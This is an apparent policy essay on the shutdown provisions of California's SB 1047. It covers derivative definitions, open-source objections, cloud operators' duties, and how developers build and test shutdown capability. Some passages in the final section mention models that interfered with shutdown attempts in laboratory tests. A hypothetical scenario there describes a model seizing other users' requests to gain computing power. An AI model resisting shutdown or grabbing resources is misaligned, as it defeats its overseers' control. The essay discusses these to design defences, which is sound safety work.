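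A company whose fine-tuning was heavy enough to create a new covered model needed its own way to stop that model. If the weights were on the original developer's servers, the company would have had to obtain the right to have the model shut down on request.

One would expect every smaller fine-tune to remain a derivative of the original, but the final text does not provide for that. Section 22602(f)(3) includes a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and then adds a condition: the computing must have cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the two definitions sort fine-tuned copies as follows:

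| Computing used for fine-tuning | Cost above $10 million | Cost of $10 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | Neither |
| Less than 3 × 10^25 operations | Covered model derivative | Neither |

Almost every real fine-tune belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with 400 billion weights, that much fine-tuning takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, which costs about 50 cents at one dollar per 10^18 operations. To spend more than $10 million at that price, a company would have to fine-tune the model on over four trillion tokens.

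The range of fine-tunes that count as derivatives also shrinks as computing gets cheaper. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so a fine-tuned copy counts if its fine-tuning used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. At 50 cents, the range starts at 2 × 10^25. Once the price falls to about 33 cents, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $10 million, and the range is empty. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have widened the range again by raising the upper limit of 3 × 10^25 operations.

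The literal reading has strange results for the shutdown duty. A full shutdown would not have to include a hospital's fine-tune on the developer's own servers, even though that copy would be among the easiest to stop. A developer could also have fine-tuned its own model on a few hundred examples, used the result for its public service, and claimed that the service no longer ran a covered model or a derivative.

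The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had closed a similar loophole in June. Under the 5 June text, most duties applied only to models that were not derivatives, and an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The committee pointed out that a developer could therefore copy its model to other hardware and call the copy exempt. Its amendments made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives. They also counted every fine-tune using up to 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative, with no minimum cost.

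The minimum cost seems to have entered the definition of a derivative by accident. Calvin listed a permanent $10 million threshold among the August amendments and explained that it would protect people who fine-tune a model cheaply from becoming developers. The threshold does that in the definition of a covered model. The drafters apparently put the same words into the definition of a derivative, where they have the opposite effect and relieve the original developer. The bill also adjusted the $10 million for inflation only in the definition of a covered model, so the two amounts would have diverged.

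A court would probably have included cheap fine-tunes despite the literal reading. It could have held that a cheaply fine-tuned copy is still a covered model in its own right, because more than 10^26 operations of training went into its weights. Or it could have treated the copy as one "combined with other software", since a hosted model always runs together with other programs. Either argument would make the rule on fine-tuned copies almost redundant. But the instruction to construe the bill liberally supports them, and it is hard to believe that the legislature meant to let a developer escape the duty by spending 50 cents.

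The gap seems to have gone unnoticed while the bill was pending. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine-tune must reach 3 × 10^25 operations before it stops being a derivative, which implies that all smaller ones are derivatives. Both descriptions match what the drafters probably intended, but neither mentions the minimum cost.

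Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody had to correct the mistake, but anyone who reuses the bill's definitions will repeat it. An easy fix is to define derivatives to include any fine-tuned copy of a covered model that is not itself a new covered model.

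## The open-source objections and the replies

Supporters of open-weight models attacked SB 1047's shutdown clause from the spring of 2024 until the veto. At first, their objection to its wording was fair. By late August the legislature had fixed the wording, and most of the argument had moved to other parts of the bill, which still held developers responsible for copies they could not shut down.

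### Downloaded copies and the "kill switch"

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, start-ups and universities whose members include Meta and IBM, put the objection most plainly in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* (May 2024). It understood the bill to require a switch that would halt a model and everything derived from it. But a developer loses control of an open model once someone else downloads it, and the bill did not explain how the switch would work then.

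By that time, people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over a million times and uploaded more than 600 models derived from it to Hugging Face. The Alliance acknowledged that no open model had yet reached 10^26 operations, but it worried that open AI would stay at its 2024 level if nobody could publish a model above that threshold and still comply. This concern was correct on a literal reading of the spring text, which included copies in the possession of any "person". The Alliance asked the legislature to limit developers' obligations to cases where they have control.

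Trade associations made the same objection. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, and its allies complained to the Senate Appropriations Committee in May that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses beyond their control. The California Chamber of Commerce repeated the complaint in nearly the same words in June, after seeing the 5 June amendments, which it called "altogether insufficient".

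Wiener (2024) had already replied on 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, that the shutdown duty applied only while a model was in its original developer's possession and ended once the developer had open-sourced it. He called the provision friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. At a town hall ten days later, he promised to clarify the duty's limits in the bill, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported the same promise. Wiener may well have intended these limits from the start, but the spring text did not plainly state them, and his letter would not have bound a court.

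The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection conceded in June that the clause had caused "constant consternation" in the open-source community. Its amendments limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled, and it told open-source users they could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". The important point was that the law would not require such a switch, since one would not have worked in open weights anyway.

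Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported on 24 June that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had published an open letter against the bill days after the amended text appeared. The firm argued that the kill switch and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim of a ban false. He wrote on 1 July that the recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession.

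The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the shutdown clause limited derivatives to those under the developer's control but put no such limit on "a covered model". The firm was right about the text, whatever Wiener and the committee had intended. The final amendments added the missing limit, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). A developer could then publish its weights and still comply with the clause, so this objection no longer applied.

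### Fears of users and investors

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was more worried about the people who download models. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that they would be more hesitant to write code and collaborate if they feared that the programs they built on would be "deleted". Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the kill switch did not apply to open models outside the original developer's control. Brookings was more forgiving of Li, because the text still contained the unlimited words "a covered model" when she published her essay on 6 August.

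Even so, the bill gave Li little reason to fear deletion. Developers cannot delete copies that others have downloaded, and the court-ordered deletion in the June text applied only to whoever had violated the law. The bill could have led developers to stop publishing new models, which is a separate and good reason to worry about open source.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House science committee, thought that kill switches would "decimate" the businesses built around AI models. Lofgren (2024) wrote on 7 August that no entrepreneur would want to build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. But the developer of a hosted model can already do that. A start-up that fears losing its model has a good reason to choose open weights, because the final shutdown duty did not cover copies held by anyone other than the developer.

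A legal duty does make a sudden shutdown somewhat more likely. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that start-ups might lose access to a model without warning if the Attorney General obtained an order against its developer. That would harm customers of hosted models, which is a reason to plan shutdowns carefully but not to think that the clause singled out open source.

The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, arguing that criminals could exploit them as easily as regulators could. Such exploitation would be a serious problem if the bill had required a hidden command inside every model, but from June a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware instead. An intruder who reached those controls could still cause an outage, so the developer would have to protect them, as it already must protect the accounts that run its servers.

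### Duties that did not depend on control

On 8 August, Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a group known for publishing open models, sent Wiener a joint letter that did not mention the shutdown clause. They objected to the requirement that developers identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and to its extension to derivatives. They argued that the maker of a word processor cannot assure anyone that no user will write a ransom note with it.

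This objection was harder to answer than the one about the kill switch, because only some of the bill's duties were limited to derivatives that the developer controlled. That limit applied to the duties on shutdown, cybersecurity and incident reports, but not to the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards or the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers therefore had to consider what a derivative might do on someone else's computer, even though they could not switch it off.

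The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared some of this concern. It wrote that it was "not clear" that it was possible to hold the original developer responsible for a model's safety until someone else's fine-tuning passed the threshold. Letting a state agency adjust the threshold later only postponed the problem.

Supporters of the bill had three replies. One was that the bill counted a harm only if a model or derivative caused or materially enabled it. Wiener's May letter contrasted asking an AI how to make a bomb, which a search engine could also answer, with using it to design a new biological weapon and plan its deployment, where the AI helps much more. The ransom note is like the bomb recipe because the criminal could have written it without AI, and a single ransom note also falls far short of mass casualties.

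Earlier versions had an even broader exclusion, which covered harms that would not have been significantly harder to cause without such a model. The committee narrowed it in June because it might have excluded a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, since the robot's maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The new exclusion covered information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. The committee admitted that this did not deal with information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

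The limits on causation rebut the word-processor comparison. But they do not help a developer whose published model made a weapon possible after somebody fine-tuned it, which is when a developer would most want protection.

Another reply relied on the fine-tuning threshold. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out in *Setting the Record Straight* that anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would take over responsibility for its safety. But Brookings noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The threshold would therefore have protected developers from responsibility for someone else's major retraining, but not for the cheap modifications that people were worried about.

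Lowering the threshold would not easily fix this. If any fine-tuning transferred responsibility, as thezvi pointed out, the publishers of open models would in effect have no rules to follow, because safety precautions are trivial to undo. A lower threshold would also have imposed a developer's duties on more people who fine-tune models. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Mozilla already thought the $10 million category could include many small open-source developers. That seems unlikely, since the $10 million counted only computing costs, but the fear would be reasonable if the threshold were $10,000.

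The best reply was that the bill never required developers to predict every possible use of their models, which Li had complained was impossible. Even the bill's earlier standard of care, "reasonable assurance", expressly did not mean certainty, and in August the legislature replaced it with "reasonable care". Brookings thought the new standard was probably less demanding but also more predictable, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years. A developer would have had to take the precautions a careful developer takes, and would not automatically have broken the law if harm occurred anyway.

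Wiener and Brookings added that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz objected that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims. But the rule it cited is about purely economic losses, so it would do little to block claims by people injured by a weapon, who have no contract with the developer. It is less certain that a court would hold a developer liable for what a criminal did with its model, and Wiener himself called this area of law unsettled.

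The standard of reasonable care still does not specify what a developer should do about open weights. If anyone can remove a model's refusals for $2.50, the developer cannot count them as much of a safeguard and would have to test whether the model is dangerous without them. If it is, the developer might be able to train a safer version without the data that makes it dangerous. Otherwise, the only reasonable precaution may be to keep the weights private.

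The objection from Mozilla and its allies is weak for harmless models, because reasonable care requires little more than testing them honestly. They were right that the bill could prevent the open release of a model that would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, but the bill was meant to do that. Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. That advice is compatible with a rule for larger models that did not exist yet, provided the rule depends on what testing finds.

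Mark Lemley of Stanford raised a narrower objection in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, that open developers could not track changes to their code or ensure that an "off switch" worked. The amendment had resolved the off-switch problem, at least for copies held by others. Tracking remained a problem because the June text also required developers to ensure that the actions of derivatives could be attributed to them. Developers had to do this only as far as "reasonably possible", and they can probably do little when a copy is downloaded anonymously.

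### Whether the release decision can replace a switch

Unlike the open-source groups, who found the bill too demanding, thezvi thought it was too lenient. He noted in June that exempting copies held by others makes an open model impossible to shut down, which defeats the requirement's purpose. Those copies may also be the ones that most need shutting down, because a developer can monitor customers of its service and cut some off, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy whose user has removed the safeguards. The same limit applied to incident reports, so the developer did not have to report what happened to such a copy.

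No wording could have made copies of openly released models stoppable, so the legislature was choosing between banning open release for every covered model, including harmless ones, and judging each model separately.

It chose the separate judgment, and it strengthened the release rule in the same June amendments that limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Based on a dictionary definition of that word, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the rule arguably only required a developer to try its best not to release the model. The committee replaced this wording with an outright prohibition, which also covered the risk from derivatives.

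A developer that published a model would still have been subject to the shutdown duty for the copies on its own servers. It would also have faced a heavier burden at release than with a closed model, at least if a court took into account that strangers could remove the model's safeguards.

One advantage of a release rule over a shutdown is that it applies before any copies exist, rather than after something has gone wrong. If testing finds that a model can help design a pathogen, keeping the weights private prevents that misuse more reliably than any later shutdown could.

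A release rule is vulnerable because it depends on getting the decision right the first time. If testing misses a dangerous ability in one model out of fifty, then after ten open releases there is an 18 percent chance that at least one such model is permanently in circulation. Testing would miss dangerous hosted models just as often, but their developers could switch them off when somebody found the problem. Users also keep discovering new ways to get more out of a model, so a careful test at release may be out of date a year later.

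SB 1047 did not state that open release requires stronger evidence of safety than hosting. A court could have inferred this from the standard of reasonable care, since people normally take more care over a step they cannot reverse, but the bill would have been better if it had said so. A legislature could also require developers to host a new model for several months before they publish its weights, so they discover at least some of its dangers while they can still shut it down.

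Enforcement was also a problem for open models. Bengio (2024), a leading AI researcher who supported the bill, saw it as a strength that developers would assess the risks themselves. Somebody can correct a poor assessment of a hosted model later, but the Attorney General would have had to stop an open model's release beforehand, and the bill seems not to have required any advance notice. The first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after release, by which time thousands of people might have the weights. The Attorney General could have asked to see the full safety protocol earlier, but would probably have needed a whistleblower to know there was a reason to. Requiring developers to give notice a few weeks before publishing a covered model's weights would have mostly solved this problem.

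The effect of the release rule also depended on which developers it covered. In a letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, argued that developers elsewhere could publish their models and Californians could download them (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz denied that the text contained such a condition. Even if Wiener was right, a foreign laboratory that did no business in the state could have published any model it liked. But a shutdown duty in California law would not have reached that laboratory's copies either.

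The release decision is a good substitute for a shutdown switch only when tests reliably show what a model can do. It also does nothing about stolen weights, which the developer never decided to release. The bill relied on its cybersecurity duties to address theft.

### Objections to the bill as a whole

Many opponents would have rejected SB 1047 even without a shutdown clause. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) quotes letters in which Meta warned that the bill would "deter AI innovation" and Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Fortune (2024) listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, and Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, among the opponents. These critics mainly objected that the bill regulated models rather than their uses. Andreessen Horowitz also considered the bill unconstitutional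 because it would burden interstate commerce.

At the May town hall, Ari Kagan, who worked with one of the bill's sponsors, answered the argument about uses. He said that the catastrophic uses were already illegal, but that this would not deter a terrorist organisation, and a prosecution afterwards would come too late. This is a good reply for the harms the bill covered, though it would not justify regulating models because of everyday fraud. Changing the definition of a full shutdown could not have settled the disagreement.

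Few opponents changed their minds after the August amendments. Anthropic shifted most clearly. It had objected to an earlier version of the bill, partly because the Attorney General could have sued before any disaster occurred. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported that after the amendments, Anthropic told the governor the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Its reasons had little to do with open weights or the kill switch. OpenAI came out against the bill that August, arguing that AI regulation should be left to Congress.

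Lofgren still opposed the bill after it was amended. In their letter of 19 August, she and Eshoo praised the "great improvements" and no longer mentioned a kill switch, but they still thought that the bill would push developers towards closed models and that Congress should deal with the subject. Lofgren welcomed the veto in September, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that eight House Democrats from California were among those who had urged the veto.

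In late August, NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and other groups acknowledged that supporters of California's SB 1047 had accepted several amendments in good faith. They still asked for a veto because no amendment had changed the decision to regulate the development of models instead of their misuse. The groups included the R Street Institute, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In June, the institute had published the *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, whose signatories predicted a gradual "phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

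Mozilla was also still warning in early September that the bill would harm the open-source community and make AI less safe, MLex reported. The AI Alliance said before the governor's decision that its concerns from May "remain". By then the legislature had limited the shutdown duty as the Alliance wanted, but not the duties over safeguards and release. In 2025 the Alliance opposed New York's RAISE Act on similar grounds, complaining that developers would be liable for downstream uses they cannot control.

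## Stopping copies through the computing provider

A developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy of its model, but if the copy runs on rented machines, the company that owns them can. Section 22604(a)(6) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". Because this duty applied to models the customer controlled, it could reach copies that the developer's own shutdown duty did not cover.

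Suppose a start-up downloads the open weights of a covered model and serves it to millions of people from rented servers. Under the bill, the original developer would have had no duty to stop that copy, and neither would the start-up, unless heavy fine-tuning had made it a developer itself. Without that fine-tuning, the bill would have required only the cloud company to be able to shut the copy down.

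### Which operators and customers the duty covered

To count as a computing cluster, a set of machines had to be usable for training AI and have a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The machines had to be connected, either directly or through another machine, by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for this work in 2024, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to meet the definition. But the bill did not specify the type of number, and the chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough on that basis. Newer chips are faster, and the Government Operations Agency could raise the thresholds for covered models but not the one for clusters. The definition would therefore have covered more operators over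 time.

The duty in section 22604 also applied only when a customer used the computing, so it did not cover a company that ran a downloaded model in its own data centre, however large the data centre was. Nor did the section cover government computing centres, because the bill's definition of a "person" excluded them. This exclusion would presumably have applied to CalCompute, the public cluster that the same bill planned, if a state body had operated it.

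An operator's duties began when a customer used computing resources "that would be sufficient to train a covered model", even if the customer only ran a model. The bill did not give a period over which to measure this use.

At 10^20 operations per second, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical speed, so they would take 29 days. The table shows how long customers with fewer chips would need, assuming H100s at 40 percent. The last column shows the time for the smallest fine-tune that creates a new covered model, since "train a covered model" arguably includes such fine-tuning.

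| Chips rented | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 3 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 495 years | 149 years |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.4 years |
| 8,000 | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 9 days |

Without a time limit, every customer would eventually use enough computing to meet the trigger. The trigger seems to have applied to each order separately, because the bill required an operator to repeat its checks before each use by a customer that "repeatedly" used that much computing. The sensible reading is that a single order had to be large enough to train a covered model within a realistic time, such as a few months. A drafter who reuses the trigger should state the period.

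Most people who run a downloaded model would never come close to the trigger. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of an 800-gigabyte model needs at least ten chips, which usually means two servers with eight chips each. If the user compresses the weights to half that size, one server is enough. Even a business running about sixty copies on 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, and probably longer, because chips serving users are often partly idle.

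How much this matters depends on the danger. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy, and the bill did not require any provider to be able to stop that copy. A model that attacks thousands of companies at once might need tens of thousands of chips, which could well meet the bill's trigger if they all came from one provider.

The customer could also spread the work over several providers so that no provider's share meets the trigger. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, warns of this and recommends that providers standardise and combine their reports.

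### What a provider can see

A computing provider can easily cut off a customer, but it usually does not know which model the customer is running. Heim and colleagues, who drew partly on six interviews with commercial providers, rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and say providers already do it widely. They found that providers could not, at the time, stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, which their systems are generally designed to prevent.

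Providers can see a good deal from outside, however:

- They know which chips a customer has rented and for how long, because they bill for them. A customer can hardly falsify this.
- They measure power use and the traffic between machines. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and exchanges little data with the internet, so a provider can probably distinguish it from a public service.
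- Some also record how heavily each chip is used. A customer can disguise these patterns, but its work will probably run more slowly.

A provider can therefore estimate how much computing a customer has used and whether the customer is training a model or running one. That is enough to apply the trigger in section 22604. But if researchers discovered that a particular open-weight model was dangerous, a provider could not search its data centres for copies, and would have to ask its customers whether they were running it or shut down everyone who might be.

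Confidential computing uses protected areas of a chip to let a customer prove certain facts about its work without revealing the rest. It may eventually help by letting customers prove which model they are running, though Heim and colleagues thought this would need further development.

More simply, providers could ask customers to declare their workloads and compare the declarations with their own measurements, as Heim and colleagues suggest. A customer could lie about the model, but most large businesses would not, and the provider would at least know which customers to contact first.

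### The identification duties

SB 1047 did not require customers to declare their models, but once a customer met the trigger, the operator had to have written procedures to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, email address and telephone number. It also had to record how the customer paid, including card numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and keep the internet address, date and time of each login or administrative action.

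For seven years, the operator had to keep records of what it did under these rules and give them to the Attorney General on request. To limit intrusion, it could ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of information about an individual employee.

These duties applied when a customer was using enough computing, but they included finding out about a "prospective customer" and its intentions. A customer might start with 500 chips and have 20,000 a year later. A careful operator would therefore have collected the information from anyone who might grow that large, which meant more customers than the bill strictly required.

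The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The March version said "deploy" instead of "train", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection changed the word in June. The change makes sense if the aim is to find new developers, but it meant operators no longer had to ask about customers who only ran a model, even though the shutdown duty covered them too.

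The bill could have limited the identification duties to large customers and applied the shutdown duty to all customers, which would have covered many more copies of downloaded models. Collecting payment details and login records from every small customer would be intrusive and expensive, but being able to cut them all off costs a provider almost nothing extra, since it already does this when somebody stops paying.

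### Who would have used the switch

Section 22604 required operators to have a shutdown capability but did not specify when they had to use it. Until June, the bill required this capability "in the event of an emergency", a phrase it did not define. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced that phrase with the reference to resources that customers use to train or operate models. The amendment made it clearer what had to be shut down but removed the only indication of when a shutdown was required.

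The bill required a developer to write down its own shutdown conditions and follow them, but it did not require this of an operator. An operator that had a working switch and refused to use it on a dangerous model would not have violated section 22604, so the Attorney General would have had little basis for suing it. The Attorney General might have sued the customer instead, but a customer that was not a developer had no safety duties under the bill.

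The operator would therefore have had to decide, under its contract with the customer, whether to cut off service. If it cut off a large customer because of a warning that turned out to be false, it might have faced a claim for breach of contract, and section 22604 gave it no protection. Providers can reduce that risk by writing a right to suspend dangerous models into their terms of service, which Heim and colleagues recommend. A legislature could also protect a provider that acts in good faith on a written warning from the developer or the Attorney General.

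Some providers would also have had a conflict of interest. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. Such a company might have to decide whether to switch off a competitor's service. It might be too eager to do so, or too reluctant because the competitor is also a very large customer.

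A shutdown by the provider could easily stop too much. The duty applied to "models", not only covered models, so an operator had to be able to stop a customer's minor systems, such as a spam filter, as well as its most powerful one. The bill did not require the operator to stop them all at once, but an operator that could not tell them apart might have no better option. Developers had to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Section 22604 did not require this of operators, although they would usually know less than developers about what depended on the model.

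The section also used the term "full shutdown", which the bill had defined with developers in mind. An operator could have argued that its duty therefore covered only models "controlled by a developer", and not the downloaded copies that make the section useful. A court would probably have rejected this argument, because the section referred to a full shutdown of "resources". Still, a safer draft would have omitted the defined term and required the operator to be able to stop the resources.

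A copy that a partner cloud company runs and sells access to could have escaped both duties. If the contract lets the cloud company refuse to stop the model, the developer probably does not control the copy. The cloud company's customers only send requests and receive answers, so they do not control it either, and section 22604 would not seem to apply. The cloud company could stop the model within minutes, but the bill apparently did not require it to have that ability. Extending the duty to models that an operator runs on its own account would close this gap.

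### Penalties and objections

An operator that violated section 22604 faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $100,000 for any later one, with a maximum of $10 million for related violations. If a customer paid its provider $100 million to train a covered model, the first penalty would be at most 0.05 percent of that sum. Reaching the maximum would take about a hundred related violations.

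These penalties were easier to impose than the much larger ones for developers because they did not require any harm or imminent threat. The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction. That may have been enough, since writing a shutdown procedure is inexpensive and a large cloud company would have had little reason to fight a court order to do it.

Public discussion of section 22604 mostly treated it as a rule about identifying customers. Wiener said it would help keep AI out of the hands of "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly Appropriations Committee in July to delete the whole section because it duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with the safety of developers. Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, so it had an interest in how the state regulated them.

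The argument about duplication was weak because the federal rules, as Heim and colleagues describe them, concerned foreign customers and would not have identified a Californian start-up. The Commerce Department had also only proposed its detailed identification requirements at the beginning of 2024. Anthropic was right that the section regulated someone other than the developer, but that was the section's main advantage for copies the developer cannot stop.

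The legislature removed a section on uniform pricing that Anthropic had also wanted to delete, but it kept section 22604. In an August letter about the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) said it was still concerned about the customer checks but expected the burden of these and several other provisions to be "manageable" if the state implemented them judiciously.

### After the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a new law on frontier AI, does not require a cloud company to be able to shut down a customer's model. The governor approved it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency from the developers of the most powerful models. It kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute but has no counterpart to that bill's section 22604, which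 covered computing providers.

The federal AI Kill Switch Act would empower an official to order that a model be stopped, which section 22604 did not. Such an order could stop a downloaded copy on rented servers only if the official may address it to the company that owns the servers. The order would also have to name the customer, or the company would need some record of which customers run the model.

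## Building a shutdown capability and testing it

A developer that hosts its own model can stop it much as a cloud company can cut off a customer. Doing so quickly, at any hour and on every machine takes mostly routine preparation, such as lists, permissions, contracts and drills.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described this preparation when there was very little public work on what to do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. Its advice draws on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. The advice applies only to models whose developer controls access, and the paper calls the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-weight models.

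### Responses short of a full shutdown

A "deployment correction" is any restriction a developer places on a model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds, which a developer can combine:

- limits on users, such as blocking particular people or admitting only an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on requests per hour
- limits on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or ending customers' ability to fine-tune
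- limits on uses, such as barring high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from the web
- shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to cutting its power or destroying it

The milder measures matter for a shutdown duty because a company whose only option is a full shutdown will often do nothing. A full shutdown breaks customers' products and may send those customers to a competitor. If the developer can instead block one group of users within minutes, it has less reason to wait for certainty before acting.

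Milder measures can also fail. In one of the report's hypothetical scenarios, attackers find ways to bypass a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but removes the model for everyone because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A developer therefore needs to decide in advance when to stop trying partial fixes. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise recommends setting thresholds for each response and monitoring continuously.

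Developers' thresholds are still at an early stage, at least for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak being used to devastate a power grid, it promised to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. But it left out the most important number for a shutdown plan, the score at which it would take a model offline.

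### Finding the copies and stopping them

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers record who has access to a model and how, whether anyone else holds the full model, and where it runs. An inventory for shutdown should also include copies that serve no customers: test systems, backups, fine-tuned versions and partly trained versions saved during training.

An inventory that staff update by hand will soon be wrong. It is better to generate it from the software that starts and stops the servers, and check it against something independent, such as the cloud bill. If the bill shows 400 chips in use that don't match any entry in the inventory, somebody should find out what they are running.

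Stopping a hosted model takes several steps. Requests normally arrive at a gateway, a program that checks the customer's access key and passes requests to a server holding the model's weights in memory. An engineer can set the gateway to refuse all requests for one model. This is quick but only stops new work. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, may keep working for hours on an earlier instruction, so the engineer must also end sessions already running.

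The next step is to end the processes that hold the weights in memory. Large services use management software that automatically restarts any process that fails, so if an engineer ends them one at a time, they may all come back. She has to set the number of copies that should be running to zero. She should then withdraw permission to read the stored weights, so that nobody restarts the model by accident. Withdrawing that permission first would not stop copies already in memory, because they no longer need the file.

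An agent may also have passwords for other systems, or may have started ordinary programs on them that keep running without the model, so the developer should cancel the passwords and look for the programs. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown controls should be on systems the model cannot alter.

Some failures happen too fast for people to handle. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. An automatic trigger helps in such cases, but one that is too sensitive takes the model offline for no reason. If an oversensitive trigger only alerts staff, they learn to ignore the alarms. O'Brien and colleagues propose a low threshold for mild responses such as output filters and a high one for shutdown.

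### Authority and contracts

A shutdown plan also has to name who may use it, including at night. In another of the report's scenarios, a hosted model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions at 1 am. An automatic limit closes the service to everyone except a short list of essential customers, who keep getting unrelated answers. By 5 am the security team concludes that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the written plan lets the team's leader order an emergency shutdown alone, so she does. The problem was actually caused by the model, which was taking over other users' requests to get more computing power.

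If the plan had required the chief executive's approval, the model would have kept running until she answered her phone. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's andon cord, which lets any worker on a production line stop it. Giving more people this power makes a mistaken or malicious shutdown more likely, so they leave open how authority should be divided. It would make sense to let many people stop a model but only a few restart it, since an unnecessary hour offline usually does less harm than restarting a dangerous model.

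A developer whose contracts promise customers a minimum uptime may hesitate to stop a model, or restart it too early, to avoid paying compensation. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies and a clause that expressly allows deployment corrections. The developer should also work out what refunds would cost before it needs to pay them.

The contract matters even more where a partner holds the weights. It should oblige the partner to stop the model on request, within a stated time, and to confirm it has done so. Each side also needs a contact who answers at night. These terms are much easier to get before the partner has the weights than during an emergency.

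### Fallbacks for customers

Customers whose work affects people's safety need a fallback if a model is shut down, such as an older model, software without AI or a human operator. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require a plan for this fallback. They also advise developers to keep records that let them warn these customers first.

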